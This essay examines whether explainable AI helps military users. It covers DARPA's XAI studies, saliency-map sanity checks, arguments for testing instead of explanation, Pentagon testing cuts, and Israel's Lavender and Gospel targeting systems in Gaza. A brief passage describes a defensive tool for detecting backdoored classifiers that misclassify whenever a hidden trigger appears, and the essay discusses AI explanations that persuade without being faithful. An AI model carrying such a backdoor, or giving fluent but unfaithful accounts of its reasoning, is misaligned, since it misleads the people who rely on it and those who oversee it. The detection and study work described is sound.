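An autonomous agent makes a long series of decisions, and a map of one picture explains very little of that series. A team at Oregon State University worked on this problem using strategy games. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes several years of the team's experiments.

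In the first study, 124 people watched an agent choose which quarter of a small battlefield to attack. One group saw no explanations, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both. Before each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted what the agent would do, and at the end they described how it worked. Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw none. The bars helped people predict the agent's choices more than the maps did, but accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

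The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of the game. They therefore built an agent that plans ahead in a game based on StarCraft II. It predicts the results of each possible action, builds a tree of possible futures, and searches the tree to choose an action. A user can replay the game, stop at any decision and look through the tree.

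The search tree gives a much more faithful explanation than a method like RISE, because the agent chooses by searching the tree, so nobody has to estimate its reasons from outside. But the whole tree is too large to show, so users see only part of it. The tree also does not explain the learned functions that the agent uses to judge how promising each future is.

The team then noticed that people also had to work out for themselves how to use the explanations. To guide them, the team borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army had developed in the 1970s. Users wrote down what they thought should happen next, watched the next part of the game, and described what had happened. Then they looked at the explanation, wrote down why they thought the agent had acted as it did, and suggested improvements.

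In the final experiment, only some participants followed the procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Everyone saw the same explanations, so the difference came from the procedure.

All the participants in this experiment had played similar games before and worked from a recording they could pause. Test operators have much the same advantages, so the result should apply fairly well to their job. The procedure also produces a written record of people's first judgements, which investigators usually lack.

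### What the user studies found

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek's slides give only brief conclusions for the programme as a whole and don't report the size of the effects.

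Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting explanations could make people perform worse.

If explanations help mostly when the system is wrong, users have to read them all, because they don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. Suppose a program is right 90 times out of 100 and each explanation takes two minutes to read. An analyst would spend 200 minutes to find at most ten errors, or at least 20 minutes per error. That is worth the time before an airstrike, but not when sorting thousands of images. Analysts might also skip the explanations after the first few dozen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not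 always consider the explanations in detail.

Other research is less favourable than Turek's summary. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared people who worked alone, saw an AI's prediction, or saw a prediction with an explanation. The prediction tended to help, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation added anything. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and the explanation made no significant difference to this. That conflicts with the finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difficulty of the tasks may partly explain the conflict, but Turek's summary is too brief to check this.

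Turek also reported a study of radiologists who checked chest scans for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. The software explained each answer by showing similar scans from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at diagnosing the patient. By DARPA's measures, they had a good mental model of the system, but this did not by itself ensure a correct diagnosis.

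In another project, people could read a self-driving car's explanations and also change its behaviour by giving it written advice. Giving advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek lists this increase in trust as a success, along with an improvement in the car's safety. However, more trust is an improvement only for people who previously trusted the system too little.

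Some of the clearest benefits went to people checking a system before anyone relied on it. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever some trigger appears in the picture. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Such a tool would be useful to armed forces that buy models or training data from outside.

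### Maps that ignore the model

While the DARPA teams were preparing their first evaluations, researchers at Google published a simple test that some popular saliency maps failed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

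The maps barely changed with two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which both work backwards from the score through the layers of the network to the pixels. Two closely related methods, plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM, passed. Some other methods gave mixed results. The numbers behind their maps changed, but a person looking at the maps could still make out the bird from the original photograph.

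In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The network memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a 0 looks like.

Adebayo and colleagues offer an explanation for this. Some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that traces outlines without a trained model. Antennas and vehicles have sharp outlines, so a method that produces such maps would highlight them whatever the network had learned.

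A map that stays the same after someone has destroyed the model cannot be a faithful account of what the model did. Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, and the map could still highlight the wrong parts. A buyer should still ask a supplier for the results of such tests, and give little weight to a demonstration with attractive pictures.

The researchers did not test RISE. It builds its maps from the classifier's scores, and random weights would change those scores. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that a related method for face recognition produced nonsense when its developers randomised the network.

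In a reply described in the 2023 paper on object detectors, other researchers argued that the test's outcome depends on the kind of pictures used. When they repeated the test on pictures that combined several objects or parts of objects, Guided Backpropagation passed. Aerial photographs often contain many objects, so a method's result on photographs of single birds may not hold for them. An armed force would need to repeat the test on its own images and network.

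### What outlasted the programme

DARPA planned to finish the programme with a software library that others could develop for military or commercial use. Kitware, a software company on one of the eleven teams, says it built the first version of its Explainable AI Toolkit in a one-year follow-on project. In November 2024, it announced a further $2.2 million contract, part of which covers work on the toolkit (Kitware, 2024). The money came from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a Pentagon programme that develops software for testing AI models across the department.

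The best-documented route from the DARPA programme into the armed forces therefore leads to test software. The developers of the toolkit, XAITK, say its saliency package is for data scientists and developers. If an explanation helps a tester notice that a network relies on parked vehicles, that finding can still reach a commander in a test report on where the system fails. The report helps the commander understand the system as a whole. But the analyst in the 2016 call wanted to know why the software had recommended one particular item, and test software does not provide that explanation at the moment of decision.

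Later DARPA work has approached trust in other ways. In the same 2021 slides, Turek proposed evaluating decisions that have no right answer by measuring how closely an AI's choices match those of chosen human decision-makers. A newer programme, CLARA, seeks AI with strong assurance by combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning for tasks such as planning courses of action. Proposals were due in April 2026, according to Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. CLARA partly returns to the readable rules of early AI, in the hope that machine learning can make up for their brittleness.

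The closest successor is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It funds university research on interpreting AI systems, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack. Ten years after the first call, the research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), says that many current methods offer only correlations of the form "this feature mattered", while the armed forces need to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress. It also warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

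AI Forge was still at an early stage in 2026. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, according to its *AI Forge* page, and planned a summer launch for the forum that will choose and fund projects. The agenda includes developing tools that keep verifiable records of an AI system's interactions, so that investigators can trace a failure through a long series of steps. It also includes tests that predict how a system will perform in the field, which some critics of explainable AI consider a better investment.

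## The proposal to rely on testing instead of explanation

Some writers on military AI propose that armed forces test each system thoroughly, teach people when to rely on it, and leave explanations of individual outputs to engineers. They would treat software much like a radio. A soldier can use a radio well without knowing how it works, but needs to know when it fails, for example behind a hill, and learns this through training and experience.

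### Soldiers as handlers

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed case for this proposal. He starts from the premise that a soldier can use a weapon responsibly if they know how it will behave where it will operate. In his view, knowing why it behaves that way might at most speed up training.

He then asks when anyone could use an explanation. If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read one during the attack. An explanation given before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition the weapon might meet. That list would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit the condition that later causes a mistake.

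With supervised systems, somebody can read an explanation, but a short one may mislead. Wood cites a photograph of a dog for which an explanation method produced two saliency maps that looked almost the same, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A long explanation may take more time than combat allows, and following it may require training in computer science. Wood also worries that commanders might assume that anyone trained on one system can operate another because both provide explanations, or that they might treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system fit to deploy.

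Wood's alternative is to treat soldiers as handlers, like those who work with combat dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but after enough training together can tell when it will behave. Wood says he can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. He could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when food is near, but the stranger wouldn't know what "faster" means for this dog. He likewise expects a soldier who has trained with a particular system to predict its mistakes better than a newcomer who reads its explanations.

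The analogy with dogs fits some systems better than others. A dog owner finds out within seconds whether there was any food. An analyst seldom finds out whether a marked building really was a command post, so years of using the program could make the analyst more confident but no better at spotting its errors. A software update can also change a system's behaviour overnight, which doesn't happen with dogs. Handlers also have to stay in the job long enough to become experts, and Hawley found that the US Army reassigned Patriot crews before they did.

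Wood still wants explainable AI for the engineers who design systems and investigate their failures. His argument also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test their systems in a wide variety of combat situations, and set them to avoid hitting the wrong targets, even if they then miss some real ones. Without those assumptions, the argument gives little reason to trust a system that nobody can explain.

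### Human reasons are hard to know too

Commanders already act on the judgement of officers whose brains nobody can inspect, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer for the American Red Cross and the US Army Reserve, collects evidence that people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable.

In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. None of them mentioned the word pair when explaining their answer, and some said they liked the box. In another experiment, people chose which of two photographed women they found more attractive, and the researcher sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily gave reasons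 for choosing the woman they had rejected.

Soldiers make similar mistakes with far worse results. In Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men building a fighting position, and their commander authorised an air attack. Kovite thinks the recent attacks probably led the soldiers to see danger, a bias they could not easily have observed in themselves.

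Asking people for their reasons does not always help either. Before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing about 40 civilians, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The reply was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile.

This evidence supports relying on tests only if armed forces are right to trust officers based on their training and record, and if a similar record would justify the same trust in software. Kovite doesn't argue for either premise, and she concludes in favour of explainable AI. People explain themselves badly, so she thinks a machine that could explain itself accurately would be easier to correct than a person. That depends on faithful explanations, which researchers still can't guarantee.

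The premise about software is also doubtful. An officer's record is informative partly because other people know roughly how officers see and think. Some image models recognised a fish by the fingers holding it, which no officer would do. A mistaken pattern in a network also affects more units than one officer's mistaken habit, because every unit running the same version is exposed to it.

### Advice that commanders cannot follow

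The arguments so far treat the lack of an explanation as a tolerable cost. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that demanding explanations could lose a war. Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer. Their argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will judge some complex military situations far better than people can.
2. The more original its advice is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand.
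3. No explanation that a commander could absorb in time would convey the real basis of the advice, and a plausible one might be a comforting fiction.

A commander who acts only on advice they understand will reject the most valuable advice and may lose to an enemy who accepts it.

Much of the evidence comes from games. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first took its 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can learn from an enormous number of practice games, whereas a war can't be replayed. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A commander who receives a baffling recommendation may therefore have no long record of success to help judge whether it is brilliant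 or terrible.

The second premise is plausible for some advice, but Hill and Blair offer no measurement of it. Some original ideas are hard to find but easy to follow once somebody points them out. Hill and Blair's opening example is General Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he cut his army loose from its supply lines. General Sherman understood the plan but thought it reckless and predicted failure. The plan worked, so the example shows a commander misjudging the risk of a plan he understood.

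Hill and Blair propose replacing explanations with cross-checks like those that artillery units use. These units calculate firing data independently and fire only if the results match within a set tolerance. Under the proposal, several separately developed AI systems would work on the same military problem. If they agreed, the recommendation would go to the commander; otherwise, people would investigate.

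Comparing the answers of separately developed systems could catch many errors. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three would be wrong in only one in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They would disagree in 27% of cases, which people would then have to examine. But separately developed systems may learn from similar data and receive the same sensor feeds. If an enemy decoy fools all three in 5% of cases, they will agree on a wrong answer at least 50 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

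The cross-check also fits poorly with the second premise. If one system finds a brilliant and unusual plan, the others may well recommend something more ordinary. The disagreement sends the plan to human reviewers, who by assumption can't understand it.

### What a test record leaves out

A test record shows how a system performed under test conditions, which may later change. Probasco and colleagues cite models that successfully predicted shopping and traffic until the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020. In war, the enemy changes the conditions on purpose. It hides its rarest and most valuable equipment, which leaves few examples for training or testing, and it may feed false information to the sensors.

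Showing that a program has a low error rate also takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that a program is wrong less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 cases without an error, because a program that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). That result applies only to cases like the ones tested. Covering five kinds of terrain in each of four seasons to the same standard would take 5,980 cases, and the enemy could make many of them irrelevant by changing its camouflage.

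Even when a system's test results carry over to real use, users can't tell from them which recommendation is wrong. Separate accuracy figures for each terrain, or a well-calibrated confidence score, only let users sort recommendations into safer and riskier groups. To find an error within a group, they need information about the particular case.

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, makes a similar argument on legal grounds in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He accepts that AI may identify targets more accurately than people do in straightforward cases. But whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting depends on the circumstances at the time, and the military advantage of an attack changes as the campaign progresses. In his view, commanders can hardly make these judgements, or verify a target, without knowing what information the system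 used and how it weighed it.

His argument is strongest on the information. A commander who learns that the images of a building are five months old can order another drone flight, and the new images may settle the matter without anyone explaining the network's calculations. Much of what Sullivan asks for is therefore knowing where the data came from and checking it independently. Explaining how the network weighed its evidence would help most when no new evidence is available.

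Another objection is that armed forces often can't test a system properly because they don't know how it works. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, write from experience at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. They complain that companies keep their methods secret and sell prototypes and concepts that are not ready for missions. They also describe planning methods that assume small changes in conditions will produce small changes in results, which is often untrue in battle. A tester who doesn't know about this assumption may never think to try abrupt changes.

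Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a supplier's methods hidden from competitors but open to government auditors. They also want armed forces to employ enough experts of their own to judge what they buy. Most of this would help testers and buyers understand the system as a whole, but it would not necessarily give every operator an explanation of every output. They warn that explanations for object-detection systems often get worse when the data change, so an explanation may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions where test results no longer apply.

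### When an explanation is worth having

Compared with accepting every recommendation, an explanation reduces errors only if it leads users to refuse more wrong recommendations than right ones. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Users who accept them all make 10 errors. If an explanation leads users to refuse 6 of the wrong recommendations but also 9 of the right ones, they make 13 errors, made up of the 9 right recommendations they refuse and the 4 wrong ones they still accept.

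That may still be worthwhile, because the explanation prevents 6 wrong acceptances at the price of 9 wrong refusals. If *A* is the cost of a wrong acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrong refusal, the explanation pays when

6*A* > 9*R*, or *A* > 1.5*R*

In a planned strike on a building in a town, wrongly accepting the AI's recommendation could kill a family, while wrongly rejecting it may only mean another day of surveillance, so the explanation would probably be worthwhile. During a missile attack on a ship, wrongly rejecting the recommendation could sink the ship, and the same explanation could do more harm than good.

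The break-even point also depends on how accurate the system is. In the example, the explanation exposes 60% of wrong recommendations and causes users to refuse 10% of right ones. At those rates, if the system is right 99% of the time, 1,000 recommendations include 10 wrong ones. The explanation exposes 6 of them and causes users to refuse 99 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is more than 16.5 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. This is a good argument for relying on tests when a system is excellent and conditions are familiar. But if accuracy falls to 70% in a new theatre of war, the explanation exposes 180 wrong recommendations per 1,000 and causes users to refuse 70 right ones. It is then worthwhile even if a wrong acceptance is only 0.4 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, provided that the explanation still works there.

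An explanation that merely persuades can instead lead users to accept wrong recommendations they would otherwise have refused. Suppose that, without any explanation, users check some recommendations themselves and refuse 3 wrong ones and 3 right ones. The system then starts to give a fluent justification for every recommendation, right or wrong, and the users stop checking and accept everything.

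| What the users do | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations refused | Total errors | Total cost if *A* = 5 and *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything without an explanation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Use an explanation that exposes errors | 4 | 9 | 13 | 29 |
| Make their own checks, without an explanation | 7 | 3 | 10 | 38 |
| Trust an explanation that merely persuades | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

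The persuasive explanation leaves the number of errors unchanged but increases the harm they cause from 38 to 50. An armed force that measured only accuracy would see no difference, and one that measured how often users accepted the system's advice might count the result as a success. As evidence of this danger, Probasco and colleagues cite research in which unfaithful explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

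The rates in the example would differ between systems and between groups of users. An armed force can find them only by running trials with its own people, so explanations need testing as well.

### Testing at the Pentagon since 2025

Before a military AI system enters service, developers normally measure its accuracy on examples they kept out of its training, and troops use it under realistic conditions in operational tests. Once it is in service, somebody should keep checking its outputs. Because conditions change, Probasco and colleagues also propose that commanders repeatedly certify that each unit can use its system properly, and withdraw the system if circumstances no longer suit it.

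The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office, oversees operational tests of major US weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, which he said would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 45 posts in January 2026.

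According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the fall came from programmes that had finished testing or ended. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost the directorate that handled emerging technologies. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes being fast-tracked to the field.

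Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO identified this as a risk but did not report a case where it had happened. Hegseth has defended faster buying by arguing that accepting more risk in acquisition reduces risk in operations, and troops who wait years for a useful system are worse off for the delay.

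The independent capacity to oversee weapons testing has therefore shrunk since 2025. These figures cover all kinds of weapons and exclude testers who work for the armed services. The services plan to invest in simulation and connected test networks, which could increase testing. But *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policy did not fully follow good practice on involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback.

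The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the office's Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, while the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, a sample too small to represent the whole department. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Continuous monitoring is how an armed force would notice that an old test record no longer applies. Four of the ten had not identified any operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in the same survey,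 the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, much as Lindelauf and Meerveld had warned.

In August 2026, the operational test office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Officials with access to the internal records can still examine how a system performed, but the public can no longer find on the office's website the test results that this proposal would substitute for an explanation.

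## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Officers who served in Israel's war in Gaza say that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants and found that it was right about 90% of the time. They say the army then let officers act on Lavender's other results without asking why it had marked each person. The Israeli military denies this and says that an analyst must always examine the evidence.

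The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023. Lavender scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends structures to strike, such as buildings and tunnels. Both are decision-support systems, since people approve the strikes.

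### Who has described the systems

The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published the first detailed accounts of the two systems, based on anonymous sources. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom describe the Gospel. *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war.

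The military replied in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It later described its procedures in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026). In between, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which drew on internal documents and more than a dozen interviews.

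| | Officers quoted by +972 | Israeli military | The Washington Post's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender does** | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | Cross-references existing intelligence in a database | Scores how likely a person is to be a militant |
| **Checks on a recommendation** | About 20 seconds for a junior militant, to confirm that he is male | An analyst's independent examination, then an intelligence officer's approval | Three minutes to five hours for many targets, but sometimes no corroboration at all |
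| **Evidence needed besides the score** | None for junior militants | Lavender can never be the only basis | Two pieces of intelligence from human work, cut to one early in the war |
| **Civilian deaths allowed per junior militant** | At first up to 15 or 20 | No general figure, because commanders assess each strike | About 15, according to an Israeli human rights group |

The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom +972 calls B., describing his own work. It covers only the identity check, and someone still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike. The Washington Post's range of three minutes to five hours suggests that 20 seconds was not typical of all vetting. But another of the Post's sources confirmed that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

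In denying the officers' accounts of what staff did, the military mostly describes what its rules require. Both could be accurate if staff ignored the rules, but the officers say that the army itself authorised the shortcut. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military and the officers mainly disagree about what happens after the software first identifies a possible target.

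The least convincing part of the military's account is its statement to the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but he stressed that people made the decisions.

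### From a score to a strike

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides target verification into deciding who legally counts as a target, classifying individuals, and identifying and locating them. Mistakes can enter at each stage, and checking the score catches only some of them.

According to +972's sources, the army used to bomb people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, it decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be a target at home. Officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people individually, so they turned to Lavender.

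Lavender learned from data on known militants and looked for the same features in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing addresses and phone numbers could raise a person's score. Anyone above a threshold became a possible target. B. said that staff lowered the threshold on days without enough targets.

Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, then tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones. The military says that most of its munitions were guided and that it takes civilians into account when choosing weapons.

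The Gospel's recommendations follow a similar route, but the program does not track individuals. It combines data such as satellite images and intercepted messages, and suggests structures for an analyst to examine. If the analyst and a more senior intelligence officer agree, the structure can become a target. An operational commander decides whether to strike it, and the military says the commander considers legal issues and expected civilian harm. According to a defence of the process in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, AI is used only in the early intelligence stage and legal advisers review the later stages.

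Software also helped estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. One soldier told The Washington Post about a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit estimated how many people were still in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided this estimate by the district's usual population. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the display turned green and the case could go to a commander.

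Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and 2,500 phones connect to the tower. The estimated share of people remaining is 25%, so the light is green. If only half of the people still there have a working phone, 5,000 remain and the true share is 50%. Children often have no phone, and many people had no power to charge one. Even a correct average would not show that one building was full of people who had fled from elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools, including the Gospel and Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

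### What 37,000 people and 90% accuracy mean

Four officers told +972 that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. This was a peak, and B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold. The figure is not a count of people attacked or killed. The officers also disagree about how long the army bombed junior militants in their homes. One said the army did so only in the first week or two of the war, while another described tens of thousands of people being added to the tracking systems weeks later.

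If 10% of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. The real number could have been much higher, because the 90% accuracy figure came from a sample taken at one time and one threshold. For example, if 20,000 people were marked at the original threshold, 90% of them militants, and a lower threshold added 17,000, only 60% of them militants, the list would contain 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 mistakes, or about 24%. B. said that at lower thresholds the program brought up police officers and civil defence workers.

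The sample check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the team included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". This made the program more likely to mark civilians whose communications looked similar. An officer could know the 90% accuracy figure without knowing whom the program counted as an operative.

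B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a relative or someone else. Checking that the named person belonged to Hamas would miss this, as would checking for a male voice if the new owner was a man. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model during use, so the same kind of mistake could keep happening.

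### What officers could see

Analysts could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it, according to The Washington Post. They would mostly see which data the prediction was based on. The information could show that someone was in a certain WhatsApp group, for example, but not how much that had raised the score. It could still be enough to catch a mistake, if the analyst noticed that the phone data were old and checked who was using the phone now.

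The reports commanders received did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person writing the report knew. A commander who does not know that a finding came from software has no reason to ask about the software's error rate.

Time limited what analysts could do with the information. The target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. Three-minute checks on 37,000 people would take 1,850 hours, or just over six hours per soldier. Five-hour checks would take 185,000 hours, or about 77 eight-hour shifts per soldier. The army could check people carefully only if it marked far fewer of them or accepted a much slower campaign.

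For research published in 2026, the sociologist Ori Schwarz interviewed Israeli reserve officers who knew the systems. They said that intelligence analysts distrusted bare probabilities and wanted a human story linking a target to Hamas. The military had abandoned many programs because users did not believe the results. To win analysts over, developers played down the AI and showed them the name of a respected officer who had already looked at the target. Analysts who had not trusted the model trusted that officer. This may have been reasonable if the officer's check was thorough, but it did not help analysts understand the software, and it made their own review less independent than it appeared.

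### Deference or permissive rules

One explanation for the large number of civilian deaths is that officers deferred to the machine. B. said he added no value except as a "stamp of approval", and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. The Washington Post heard that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

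There is also evidence that people questioned the software. AP (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than in the week before the war. Schwarz recounts some of the errors AP reported. In one, a program mistook a list of high school students for a list of possible militants, but officers noticed before the mistake could affect about 1,000 teenagers. In another, a false translation made a phone call sound incriminating, and someone caught it only by chance.

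Shereshevsky (2026) warns in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence. He and two colleagues found no evidence of it in their own experiment. Other researchers have tested Israeli personnel with a replica targeting system.

Much of what the officers describe does not fit automation bias well. They knew about the 10% error rate, and one said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". The army had decided how much error to accept. An officer who expects one target in ten to be wrong, and approves all ten because the rules allow it, has not overestimated the system's accuracy.

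The other explanation is that commanders chose permissive rules and the software helped carry them out. On this account, the important decisions were to attack junior militants at home, allow more civilian deaths in each strike, and require less evidence. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts in law and technology argue that human decisions caused the destruction. The first +972 investigation quotes the military's spokesman as saying, two days after the Hamas attack, that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

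A simple calculation shows how much the rules could matter. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such homes, everyone inside dies, and 90 of the 100 men Lavender marked are militants.

| | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| 90 homes where the marked man is a militant | 900 |
| 10 homes where he is a civilian | 110 |
| **Total** | **1,010** |

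If analysts caught every mistake and the army cancelled those ten strikes, 900 civilians would still die, about 11% fewer. If the army attacked ten real militants in their homes instead, 1,000 civilians would die. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike would have stopped all 100 attacks, if the estimates were right. B. said that attacking became very difficult when the army lowered the limit to five, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

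The two explanations overlap, because an order to accept Lavender's results without checking them is both a permissive rule and a cause of deference. But if the problem is deference, analysts need to see the evidence for each score and have time to question it. If the problem is the rules, the people who set them need to know how many more mistakes a lower threshold causes, and how badly a phone count can underestimate the number of people in a building. They also have to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable, which they cannot do just by understanding the software.

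The officers' accounts support the second explanation more strongly, but nobody can tell how many deaths each explanation accounts for. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, Israeli military data indicated that 83% of those killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That figure covers all Israeli attacks, including many that involved neither Gospel nor Lavender.

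### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem think these systems could greatly increase destruction even if every recommendation were correct. International humanitarian law does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every target. Software that finds targets faster partly removes that last limit, so an army can come closer to doing all that the law allows.

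Shereshevsky compares human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike killed two civilians, and the target's military value made this lawful, strikes on the analysts' targets would kill 200 civilians and strikes on the system's would kill 36,500. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. This test applies to each attack separately, so a lawyer could approve every strike without considering the total. Fully understanding each recommendation would not show an analyst the total either.

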